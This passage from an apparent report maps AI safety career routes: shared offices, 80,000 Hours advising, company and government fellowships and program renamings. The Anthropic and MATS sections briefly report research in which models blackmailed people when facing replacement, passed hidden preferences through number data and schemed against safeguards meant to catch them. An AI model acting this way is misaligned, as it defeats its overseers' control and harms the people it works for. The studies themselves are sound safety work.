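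The founders chose London partly because it was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. The British government had also just set up its AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. Visas were another reason. MATS found that foreign researchers could get permission to work independently in London for up to six months, while visits to the United States were typically limited to three.

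The first tenants were Apollo, BlueDot and Leap Labs, a small research company. LISA also hosted ARENA, MATS extension fellows, and the research programs LASR Labs and PIBBSS. Individual researchers came from universities including Oxford and Imperial College, and from Anthropic. LISA added Pivotal to the list in a later strategy document.

MATS has published the best figures on how much fellows used the office. Of the 36 people in its 2024 extension, 45% were based at LISA, a little below the share MATS had reported earlier. Another 11% were at FAR Labs in Berkeley, and the rest worked remotely. Among those who signed up for LISA, 58% came regularly and 17% came rarely or never. Most remote fellows cited visas or personal reasons, but some already in the United States preferred not to work in Berkeley.

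The London fellows' neighbors included possible employers, and MATS arranged a visit to Google DeepMind, where fellows discussed their projects with safety researchers. But when MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 fellows about five months after the extension, it found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and done so. One person had taken a technical job outside safety at such a company, and three were unemployed. The sample is small and doesn't separate LISA's users from remote fellows, but access to the companies' researchers was apparently not enough to overcome a shortage of jobs.

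### Lighthaven, FAR Labs and other venues

Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, opened an earlier shared office in Berkeley in August 2021. Lightcone described it as a place for "x-risk/EA/rationalist things" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It decided to close the office by the end of March 2023. By then, Lightcone estimated, 500 to 600 people had used it, including guests and partygoers. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month.

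Lightcone also runs Lighthaven, where MATS used the full campus for its winter 2023-24 program. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025) describes Lighthaven as a gated complex of five buildings where the Rationalists, a community concerned with AI risk, regularly meet people from the technology industry. FAR Labs, the Berkeley office that some MATS extension fellows used, belongs to FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit.

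Arcadia Impact runs another shared office in London, the LEAH Coworking Space, for students and professionals working on "impactful projects". LISA's founders said theirs was the only London office exclusively for people in AI safety.

### Who gets in

LISA chooses new members with help from an advisory board of people from its current member organizations. The criteria include an applicant's research, agreement with LISA's mission, and "cultural fit". Individual residents generally need a record of good safety research or a convincing reference, for example from a MATS mentor, a PhD supervisor or an employer.

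Before its public announcement, LISA found its tenants entirely by word of mouth. An accomplished machine learning researcher who knew nobody in AI safety would probably not have heard of it. The announcement and open application form partly removed that obstacle, but the researcher would still have to convince the board that they were committed to safety.

Cost is less of a barrier. LISA lets some short-term visitors in free and charges long-term residents according to their circumstances. It also encourages applications from people who can't pay. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* records a £640,000 grant toward the office.

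Constellation publishes clear terms for its fellowships, but on its home page it offers ongoing access only to "select individuals and teams" without saying how it selects them. This gives its staff a good deal of discretion.

In March 2023, while Redwood still ran Constellation, a group of anonymous critics argued that running the office made Redwood a gatekeeper for the whole field. Redwood decided who could use the office, and the other people there included staff of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder. At least ten people, five of them Constellation members, had told the critics they felt pressure to conform or defer to others there, for example in conversations at lunch.

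One reader objected that every organization puts some social pressure on its members, so the complaint was too vague to judge. The critics agreed that it was hard to evaluate and rewrote the passage, but maintained that the pressure was stronger at Constellation than at similar offices. An ARC Evals employee replied that she had never felt she had to defer to anyone there. She added that the office had saved ARC Evals from finding its own space when it was starting out. A Constellation manager said the organization cared about being welcoming and asked for more feedback.

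The complaints about lunch came from unnamed people and may not describe the office now. The concern about gatekeeping is easier to assess because it follows from how the office worked. A newcomer whom Redwood turned away lost the chance to meet a major funder and several employers informally. Constellation's independence from Redwood reduces the conflict of interest, but someone still has to choose who gets a desk, and admission is more valuable now that more people use the building.

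An office with no admission rules might still have attracted few outside academics. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

### Neighbors from inside and outside the movement

The offices make it easy for staff to move between programs with effective altruist origins. Henry Sleight, for example, has been an Astra fellow, built up MATS's London program, and sat on LISA's advisory board. He now works at Constellation. Fox worked on both ARENA and LISA. The posts collected in *James Fox* include ARENA's call for its sixth round and a job advertisement for LISA's chief executive.

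Both offices also have current ties to the movement itself. According to Constellation's staff page, its interim chief executive previously worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. The movement's opportunities board lists the *Astra Fellowship* and includes "direct/increased engagement with EA" among its tags. In London, LISA has hosted a talk by William MacAskill and a session for people returning from an effective altruism conference. It also held a dinner, advertised as LISA's *Dine & Align*, for 30 fellows from ERA and a related biosecurity program.

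Other people in the buildings came from different backgrounds. One of the two managers who lead Constellation's research programs came from the UK's AI Security Institute and was a management consultant before that. Another manager spent seven years at Tesla, and the head of Constellation's briefings for senior decision-makers worked in civil rights litigation. Their biographies show no ties to effective altruism, though some of them may have ties that aren't mentioned.

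A fellow who arrives with no connection to effective altruism can still pick up its ideas and contacts at the office. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, told Constellation that conversations there were "an essential part" of forming his views on how AI could cause harm and which research mattered most. He also gained a network that has helped his career.

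## 80,000 Hours as a route into the programs

People who have never visited Constellation or LISA can still hear of the programs through 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice and is named for roughly the number of working hours in a career. MATS refers applicants to it for advice, and ARENA advertises on its job board.

### From earning to give to AI

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011 and called it High Impact Careers for the first year or so, according to the EA Forum. It grew out of a student society at Oxford. At first it strongly emphasized "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. From about 2015 it steered people toward research, advocacy and policy instead. After FTX collapsed, it rewrote its career guide and used Sam Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale about earning to give.

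80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its staff kept covering many others. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it committed them instead to helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. They would keep old articles on other subjects online but didn't expect to publish new ones unless the subject affected AGI. They could still cover pandemics, for example, where AI makes them more likely.

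The original statement was that companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. In 2026 the staff changed this to "within the next decade". They now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they think neither is more than 50% likely.

80,000 Hours said that its values hadn't changed and that the principles of effective altruism had "deeply informed" them, but that it would put less work into building the movement. One reader objected that 80,000 Hours brought a great many people into effective altruism, and that the announcement hardly seemed to address what the movement would lose.

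Until April 1, 2025, 80,000 Hours belonged to Effective Ventures, an umbrella organization that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can. It is now two British organizations. 80,000 Hours Limited, a nonprofit but not a charity, runs the services. The 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, receives donations and owns the intellectual property. On the EA Forum, a staff member explained that British regulators don't consider some of the work clearly charitable, such as advising someone who might join a for-profit company. The Charity Commission's *80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION* lists three purposes for the charity, none of which mentions AI: careers advice for people up to 25, education about working in the charity sector, and research on poverty.

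80,000 Hours kept ties to the movement after the separation. When it announced its new boards, the chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism had a seat on both (80,000 Hours, 2025). Coefficient Giving is the largest donor to 80,000 Hours.

### Articles, videos and job listings

Most people who use 80,000 Hours never speak to anyone there. Its website had 6.6 million visits in 2024. Its section on AI careers, *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, covers nine kinds of work, including technical research, governance, computer security and field-building. Jobs in effective altruism organizations come under a separate heading. A new edition of the career guide came out as a book in May 2026, with two new chapters on AI.

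The podcast team released 45 interviews in 2024. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context, with a film about *AI 2027*, the scenario that two former Astra fellows worked on. By May 2026 it had more than 10 million views. The film's makers chose a story for people who didn't yet know or trust them, so many viewers probably had no connection to effective altruism.

80,000 Hours also spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025. In its latest full review, 80,000 Hours (2025) concluded that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising people cheaply enough and planned to cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million. BlueDot's first LinkedIn advertisements were similarly disappointing, but its later ones did better.

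The job board is the most direct route to the programs. It listed about 5,500 vacancies in 2024, and users clicked on them nearly a million times. A separate page collects courses, fellowships and internships for people who need experience before they can get a job. The board also lists jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and one critic complained that some of these jobs aren't in safety.

### From an application to a call

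Tomas, an invented applicant, has been a security engineer at a bank in Dublin for eight years and wonders whether he could work on AI safety. He spends about ten minutes filling in a form about his situation and his thoughts on his career. The form also lists things he might have read.

On its application page, *Talk through what's happening in AI*, 80,000 Hours recommends that applicants know either its own material or the wider effective altruism movement. It suggests its career guide, a ten-part podcast introduction to effective altruism, *The Precipice*, or an introductory EA program. It says a call might be worthwhile for someone who has tried at least one of these and liked the ideas.

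An automated system makes the first assessment, using criteria staff developed from reviewing more than 20,000 applications by hand. If 80,000 Hours is highly confident that a staff member would agree with the system, the decision can take effect without anyone reading the application. Tomas gets a reply within two or three weeks and picks one of five advisers for a video call.

On the call, the adviser questions his reasons for leaving the bank and tells him which jobs employers find hard to fill. The adviser might suggest a BlueDot course to learn the arguments, followed by the security track at MATS. Because employers struggle to hire experienced people, the adviser might instead tell him to skip the training and offer to introduce him to a hiring manager. 80,000 Hours made more than 1,500 introductions last year to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators.

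Some real advisees describe a similar sequence. Zac Kenton, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, says introductions from 80,000 Hours played a big part in getting him an internship at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. 80,000 Hours also helped him win an effective altruism grant for AI safety research. Rosie Campbell found a job at the Center for Human-Compatible AI as a direct result of advising. 80,000 Hours chose these testimonials, and neither person mentions a bootcamp or fellowship. In its latest full review, the organization counted calls and jobs but didn't report how many advisees went on to a training program.

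Ruth would be a less obvious candidate than Tomas. The advisers speak to students, but they now focus on people who could make a big difference soon, often those with at least five years of work experience. She could instead use the AI adviser, which needs no application and recommends vacancies from the job board.

The table gives the number of applications and calls for each year, from 80,000 Hours, with the ratio between them.

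| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

The last column only approximates an acceptance rate, because some people have more than one call and someone who applies in December may not speak to an adviser until the next year. For 2021 the ratio is 38%, but 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* put the share of applicants the organization had spoken to at about 50%. 80,000 Hours also revised some of its older figures when it changed how it tracked them. It hasn't given an acceptance rate for 2024, but getting a call has clearly become much harder, since applications more than quadrupled between 2021 and 2024 while calls rose by a little over half.

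Advising has probably stayed about the same size since then. The four advisers working in late 2025 planned roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, or about 1,200 a year at that rate, although 80,000 Hours was also hiring.

### Evidence of its effects

On its advising page, 80,000 Hours says that 95% of the people it has advised would recommend the service to a friend and 76% changed their plans to something "higher impact". The page omits how many people answered, when they were asked, and who judged the impact of the new plans. Advisees rated the usefulness of their calls at 6.03 out of 7 on average in 2024, but this rating doesn't measure whether the calls changed their careers.

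The evidence for the job board is better because 80,000 Hours asked employers as well as users. In its *Half-year update* for late 2025, 80,000 Hours reports that it surveyed 91 organizations and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organizations that gave usable answers, people from the job board made up about 21% of the top candidates. The other 46 may have found the board less useful, so the true share across all 91 could be lower. But 80,000 Hours doesn't hear about every placement and thinks its running total is too low. It counts fellowships, including MATS, as well as jobs.

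80,000 Hours' headhunting team tries to find people employers would otherwise miss. A hiring manager describes a vacancy, and the team searches its records and sends back a list of names. 80,000 Hours paused this service in January 2021 and restarted it in 2023. In the first part of 2025, it identified 15 cases in which an organization hired someone who hadn't applied by another route and whom it wasn't otherwise considering. 80,000 Hours took this to mean that the jobs would probably have gone unfilled.

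The facts of the 15 cases don't fully support that conclusion. Without the search, the employer might have hired its second choice or found someone a month later. The candidate might also have taken another job in AI safety, in which case the search didn't add anyone to the field. The cases are still stronger evidence than a satisfaction score, because an employer can check whether a candidate was already on its list. But there are few such cases. By its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours had run 491 searches since the restart and knew of 24 placements in which the search made some difference, though it may not have heard about the most recent ones.

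By August 2026 the headhunting team had more than 16,000 people in its database and had helped place over 40 since the start of 2025. De Santis, who coordinated a set of job advertisements for 80,000 Hours that month, wrote that about half of the people hired for the jobs the team tried to fill had never been in the database. They could still have used the website or belonged to an EA group. 80,000 Hours wants to find more candidates by working with fellowships, so in future people might reach 80,000 Hours through MATS or Astra, instead of the other way around.

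80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022 and summarized the results for the Centre for Effective Altruism. It reported that 61% of respondents had already heard of effective altruism when they first encountered 80,000 Hours. At the time of the survey, 38% described their involvement in effective altruism as considerable or high, and 28% described it as mild or none.

The summary doesn't give the total number of respondents or a response rate, and 80,000 Hours couldn't have calculated a meaningful rate because it advertised the survey so widely. It used its newsletter and podcast, the EA Forum, EA Facebook groups and paid advertisements, and wrote to people it had advised, some rejected applicants, and people who had said it helped them get a job. People close to the movement were therefore more likely to see the survey, and satisfied users were more likely to answer it. This also weakens the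 finding that 61% named 80,000 Hours as the most influential EA resource for their careers.

In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in the movement. Nearly a fifth of respondents had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, which raised the figure. Without them it is 53%, still higher than for any other influence.

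### What a referral proves

Suppose two people name 80,000 Hours on their ARENA applications. One searched the web for machine learning jobs, found the 80,000 Hours job board and clicked on ARENA. The other spent two years in a local EA group, where an organizer recommended the same job board. ARENA would record the same referral source for both, although only the second came through the effective altruism community.

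The 15% of people on BlueDot's March 2024 course who came through 80,000 Hours had used a service that effective altruists founded, but that doesn't show that they knew about the movement, let alone agreed with it.

How much a person learns about effective altruism from 80,000 Hours also depends on which service they use. A person can use the job board without reading anything about the movement, and a YouTube viewer may not notice who made the film. Someone who has had an advising call has probably read about at least some of the movement's ideas, because 80,000 Hours asks people to do so before they apply. Even then, Tomas might have read the career guide for its practical advice and cared little about the philosophy.

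Fellowship applications could also understate the role of 80,000 Hours. In the 2024 community survey, some people who said they had first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact explained that the contact had sent them to 80,000 Hours. On a fellowship application, people like these might write only "a friend".

Programs could separate these cases with four questions:

- Which 80,000 Hours service, if any, led you to this program: the job board, an article, the podcast, a video, an advising call or something else?
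- How did you first find 80,000 Hours: a search engine, an advertisement, a recommended video, a friend or colleague, an EA group or event, or another way?
- Before you first used 80,000 Hours, had you taken part in an effective altruism group, event or course?
- Have you taken part in one since?

The person who found the job board through a search engine would answer no to the third question, and the member of the local group would answer yes. The fourth question would identify people who came to effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. They may be fairly common, since about a quarter of the newest members in the 2024 survey had first heard of the movement there. That figure covers only people who joined, so it doesn't measure how many 80,000 Hours users never did.

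80,000 Hours asked some of this in 2022, including how people had first heard of it, but a fault in the survey software seems to have made many respondents miss that question. Its scale for measuring involvement in effective altruism would also be a poor one for programs to copy. The scale lists about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website as an example of "mild" engagement and applying for career coaching as an example of "considerable" engagement, so Tomas could count as considerably engaged simply because he had applied for a call.

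Applicants might also shape their answers to suit whoever reads them, by emphasizing a connection to effective altruism or hiding one. A program could reduce this by keeping the answers from the people who choose the fellows, and by telling applicants so on the form.

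## Fellowships run by AI companies and governments

Tomas, the security engineer in Dublin, could apply to an AI company instead of a nonprofit. Anthropic and OpenAI both run fellowships in AI safety, and governments pay for research and placements. Companies and governments have their own money, so they could offer a way into the field that doesn't depend on effective altruism.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

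Anthropic launched its fellows program in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. The company had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. It wanted the program to help mid-career technical professionals who were interested in AI safety but didn't know how to move into the field.

Anthropic's first fellows were due to start in March 2025 and work for six months. They would not be Anthropic employees or work in its offices. They would run their experiments on openly available models and public interfaces, so they would not need access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic offered each fellow $2,100 a week and budgeted about $10,000 a month per fellow for computing and other research costs.

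Anthropic's program now lasts four months and pays much more than it used to. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Its listing for the January 2027 economics and policy track offers a higher stipend of $4,615 a week, or about $20,000 a month. MATS pays its fellows far less, though it also covers housing and meals.

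Outside organizations do much of the administration. In a 2025 listing, Anthropic said a "third-party talent partner" would employ its fellows. For the 2026 cohorts, Constellation managed applications and interviews and ran the Berkeley workspace. Fellows could also work in a shared office in London, or remotely from the United States, Britain or Canada.

Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship submit references, take technical tests, and have interviews and research discussions. Anthropic's researchers then describe possible projects to the successful applicants, who choose one and shape it with a mentor. At MATS, by contrast, most mentors choose their own fellows.

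The best available estimate of the acceptance rate is third-hand. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites a LessWrong guide from May that put the rate near 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications, which would mean about 32 places. MATS had 120 places for a similar number of applicants in summer 2026.

Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who must live in one of the three eligible countries during the program. If Tomas is an Irish citizen, he could move to London without a visa. An equally good engineer in Lagos or Bangalore would first have to get permission to work some other way. MATS, by contrast, helps foreign fellows with visas.

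By September 2026, Anthropic's fellowship had five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. The University of Southern California's engineering school advertised them to its students (USC Viterbi, 2026). Two of these names describe general AI engineering, so an Anthropic fellowship is no longer necessarily in safety.

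### What the fellows produce and where they go

In one of the best-known projects, fellows studied how one model can pass a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those sequences. The student developed the same preference, although the data contained no references to owls. Filtering the data didn't prevent this. The effect occurred only when both models had started from the same base model, and it could also pass on harmful tendencies. The finding matters for safety because companies often train new models on the output of older ones.

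Other fellows put 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could read sensitive information and send emails. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or were given a goal that conflicted with the company's. AI agents built in a security project found flaws in blockchain contracts that exposed $4.6 million to theft.

Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from it. The listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts put the share of earlier fellows who produced papers at over 80%, but Anthropic has since attributed that figure to a single earlier cohort. Recent fellows may also need more time to publish.

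Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety. If most of the 200 belong to those cohorts, that is about 60 or 70 people. Anthropic can count its own hires exactly, so the figure is more reliable than one from an alumni survey. In the earlier listing, Anthropic said that over 40% had received a full-time offer. Some fellows may have declined their offers, but the two figures probably cover different groups, so the gap doesn't show how many did.

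The program is partly a long job interview, since Anthropic can watch fellows work for four months before deciding whether to hire them. The hiring rate shows that the fellowship leads to jobs at the company but, as with BlueDot's and MATS's job figures, some of the people counted might have entered the field without it.

### Anthropic's programs for experienced people

In late 2026 Anthropic opened a residency for technical founders, senior engineers and professors in quantitative subjects. Residents stay for six weeks to six months and earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. They don't need a background in machine learning, and the program includes time to study it. Anthropic argues that as models improve, researchers' judgment about which questions to pursue matters more, and that senior people from other fields often already have this judgment.

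Anthropic has a separate four-month fellowship for people in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers fellows $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months to test and improve how Anthropic's model Claude reasons about their subject. Applicants need to have a PhD, be finishing one, or have equivalent research experience, and they need to use Claude in their daily work. The minimum qualifications don't mention catastrophic risk or earlier work on AI safety.

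A philosopher could get this fellowship without having read Bostrom or attended a BlueDot course. But much of the job is making Claude more useful to experts, so counting every participant as a new safety researcher would be misleading.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on April 6 as a pilot. The first round runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, so there are no results yet. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and must produce substantial work by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). They get credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*, fellows receive a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing credits, the same as Anthropic was offering at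 the time.

OpenAI invited applications from people in computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy and human-computer interaction. Its priorities included severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents, as well as ethics and privacy. This is a broader idea of safety than in MATS's or Astra's calls for applicants, which concentrate on catastrophic risk.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two teams working on the risks of very capable AI. The timing may have been deliberate, but OpenAI must have arranged the mentors and the workspace earlier.

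That workspace is at Constellation, and fellows can work there or remotely. OpenAI gave a Constellation email address for questions about applications, so applicants could contact the same organization about the OpenAI, Anthropic and Astra fellowships.

Google DeepMind seems to have no comparable safety fellowship, but its researchers supervise fellows in other programs. In MATS's *Google DeepMind* stream, fellows work on AI systems that might scheme, meaning that they pursue their own goals while pretending to cooperate. A fellow might build a test for scheming or try to defeat a safeguard meant to catch it. One mentor, David Lindner, works on the company's AGI safety team in London. His MATS page, *David Lindner*, lists an interest in whether a model's written reasoning is reliable enough for people to supervise the model by reading it.

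Google DeepMind supervises participants in this stream, while MATS handles admission and support. Participants therefore enter through a program with effective altruist founders, even if they think of it as working with Google DeepMind.

### Government grants and placements

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) brings outside researchers into the field through grants. Its biggest program is the Alignment Project, a fund that opened in 2025. In the first round, UK AISI awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with up to £1 million for each. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). The funded projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

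An economist who wins one of these grants could use it to hire a doctoral student, who could then spend three years on alignment without applying to a fellowship, taking a safety course or visiting Berkeley. Research grants are therefore one of the more plausible routes into the field that bypass the effective altruist programs. Nobody counts these students the way MATS and ARENA count their alumni, so it's hard to compare the size of the two routes.

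Some of the money comes from companies and philanthropic organizations. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organizations Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures among the backers. According to Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), and Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed. OpenAI's commitment equals about a fifth of the first round, although some of it may be for later rounds.

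UK AISI has smaller programs too. The UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025 for work on AI misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure. Another program gave 20 grants of up to £200,000 for research on what could go wrong when hospitals, energy grids and other services depend on AI. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, contrasts this with safety funding's usual focus on the models themselves. A hospital engineer or an expert on power networks might have a better chance of getting one of these grants than a typical MATS applicant.

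Some government AI fellowships have little to do with safety in the sense used by MATS or UK AISI. The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* sought specialists in building AI models and secure systems to spend a year in Britain's technology ministry, the parent department of UK AISI, building tools for tasks such as processing sensitive documents and applying planning rules. Fellows could also work on Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, according to Government Technology's *$1 million AI fellowship to innovate public services*. Meta provided the $1 million for the fellowship. Applicants needed technical skill but did not need a view about existential risk, and they would probably leave with experience of putting AI into government offices rather than of making powerful models safe.

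The European Commission's nearest equivalent, the Blue Book traineeship, is also a general program. It places graduates in Commission departments for five months, and some of them could work on AI regulation. Trainees don't need a connection to the AI safety field, and those placed in departments that don't work on AI regulation wouldn't gain one.

### The Horizon Fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places people who understand AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. Fellows work full-time for their hosts, but Horizon pays them. In 2022 it took over from a technology policy fellowship that Open Philanthropy had started the year before. Applicants don't need previous policy experience.

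In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through Horizon. Some worked for senators with leading roles in AI legislation. Critics feared that one donor's money was drawing lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from existing problems such as biased algorithms. Some people who worried about catastrophe also supported strict licensing rules, which critics thought could protect the largest AI companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had ties to some of those companies.

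Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not exist to pursue particular policy goals. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan and says host offices direct the fellows' work.

Outside groups have long paid for experts to work in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists there since 1973, and a small office may have nobody else who understands a technical subject. The stronger part of the criticism is that so much of the money came from one source with a known interest in AI risk.

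Horizon's reply doesn't fully answer that point. A funder can leave every decision to the host office and still influence policy by choosing which kinds of expert the office can get for free. But the grants alone don't show that fellows gave slanted advice. Better evidence would be an anonymous survey of fellows' views on AI before and after their placements, along with the views of applicants Horizon rejected.

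The Federation of American Scientists, a charity that atomic scientists founded in 1945, long before effective altruism existed, also has a fellowship about AI risk. Its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces people who are developing policy ideas on biosecurity, training the safety workforce, and testing advanced models for government use.

### How the programs do on the four tests

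The table covers the tests for founders, funders and recruitment. It omits the fourth test, on participants' beliefs, because none of these programs seems to have published a survey that could settle it.

| Program | Founders in effective altruism? | Main source of money | Evidence on recruitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Fellows | Unclear | Anthropic | Both EA and university listings; no figures |
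| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | No evidence | OpenAI | EA listing; no figures |
| Google DeepMind stream | Yes, through MATS | MATS's donors | MATS applicants |
| Alignment Project | No evidence | Governments, companies and foundations | Applicants from 466 institutions |
| Horizon | Yes, through Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy in its early years | No figures |

Anthropic's history makes it harder to separate its money from effective altruism. Its early investors included FTX and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Anthropic now earns money from its customers, so it is hard to treat a stipend it pays in 2026 as a donation from the movement. But the company's links to effective altruism are older and closer than a newcomer to the field might assume from the label "AI company".

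There is little evidence on how Anthropic and OpenAI recruit their fellows. Effective altruism's opportunities board lists Anthropic's program as *AI Safety Fellow* and OpenAI's as *Safety Fellowship*. USC Viterbi advertised Anthropic's program to engineering students, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* presented it to technology workers as a chance to change careers. Only the companies' application forms could show whether applicants heard of the programs through these listings or elsewhere.

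Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships are open to people from outside effective altruism, and neither requires previous work on AI safety. Anthropic says its fellows don't need a PhD, published papers or earlier machine learning experience, and that successful ones have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. They must be fluent in Python, and Anthropic looks for people who are "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". OpenAI's announcement lists research ability and good technical judgment as criteria but doesn't specify a motive.

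### The same mentors and managers

The fellowships run by AI companies have their own budgets, but many of the people who run them come from the older effective altruist network.

Ethan Perez leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and is a possible mentor for its fellows and residents. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, he became interested in AI safety after finding the organization's advice as a computer science student, and then read *Superintelligence*. His biography on FAR.AI's website, *Ethan Perez*, lists a PhD in language processing at New York University, funded by the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy. He also spent time at Google, Facebook and DeepMind. His background therefore includes both effective altruism and machine learning.

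Henry Sleight, the former Astra fellow who built up MATS's London program, went on to manage the Anthropic Fellows Program from Constellation. In *Hi, I'm Henry!*, he describes supervising more than 15 projects at a time. Before working on AI safety, he co-founded the Global Challenges Project, which has run workshops on existential risk for students.

Peter Wallich, who now co-leads the Constellation team that supports the Astra, Anthropic and OpenAI fellows, came from government. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page on him, he worked with AI companies on voluntary commitments before Britain's 2023 AI safety summit and was later a senior risk adviser at UK AISI. One of the team's research managers previously worked for Pivotal and ERA and held a summer fellowship at SERI.

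People also move in the other direction. Constellation says that members of Astra's first cohort now work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers mentors from UK AISI and Google DeepMind, and GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* mentions alumni in the American, British and EU governments. MATS says that fellows in its Anthropic stream often receive money and supervision to finish their projects after the program, and that some then take jobs at the company.

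A physicist who finds Anthropic's program through a university careers page and joins it may have no connection to effective altruism, but could still work at Constellation with a manager from MATS and a mentor who found the field through 80,000 Hours. UK AISI's grants are more separate from these organizations, because researchers can stay in their own departments and choose their own students.

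## Program names since 2022 and the reasons for changing them

Several of the programs on these managers' résumés have since changed their names. Three of the fellowships had left the institution or country in their old name, which would explain their new names without any attempt to play down links to effective altruism. An outsider could reasonably suspect such an attempt, because most of the programs' name changes came after FTX collapsed in November 2022 and some removed the words "existential risk".

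The table also includes the funder Open Philanthropy, because its old and new names both appear in the programs' records.

| Old name | New name | Date | Stated reason | What else changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | AI Safety Fundamentals | By October 2023 | None known | BlueDot added governance and biosecurity courses |
| AI Safety Fundamentals | Separate titles, such as AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety | 2025 | None known | Courses became monthly |
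| SERI MATS | MATS | Between June and October 2023 | None known | The program left Stanford's initiative |
| ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) | Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security (MATS) | After spring 2025 | None known | More tracks and many more fellows |
| Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative fellowship | Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) | 2023 | None known | It became a separate nonprofit project |
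| Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) | Pivotal Research | 2024 | None known | The fellowship moved from Geneva to London |
| PIBBSS | Principles of Intelligence | 2025 | None known | Nothing obvious |
| Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | November 2025 | To mark its work with more donors | It invited other donors to join its funds |

PIBBSS stood for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and its new name is nearly the same as the beginning of that phrase.

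### How SERI MATS became MATS

In April 2023 the program was still called the "SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program". *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*, its call for applicants, described it as a joint project of the existential risk initiatives at Stanford and Berkeley. By October the organizers were calling it "MATS (previously SERI MATS)" in *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, without explaining the change.

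The program hadn't finished changing its name by November 2023. That month, its community manager advertised MATS on a mailing list for theoretical computer scientists but signed the message with a serimats.org email address (Drew, 2023).

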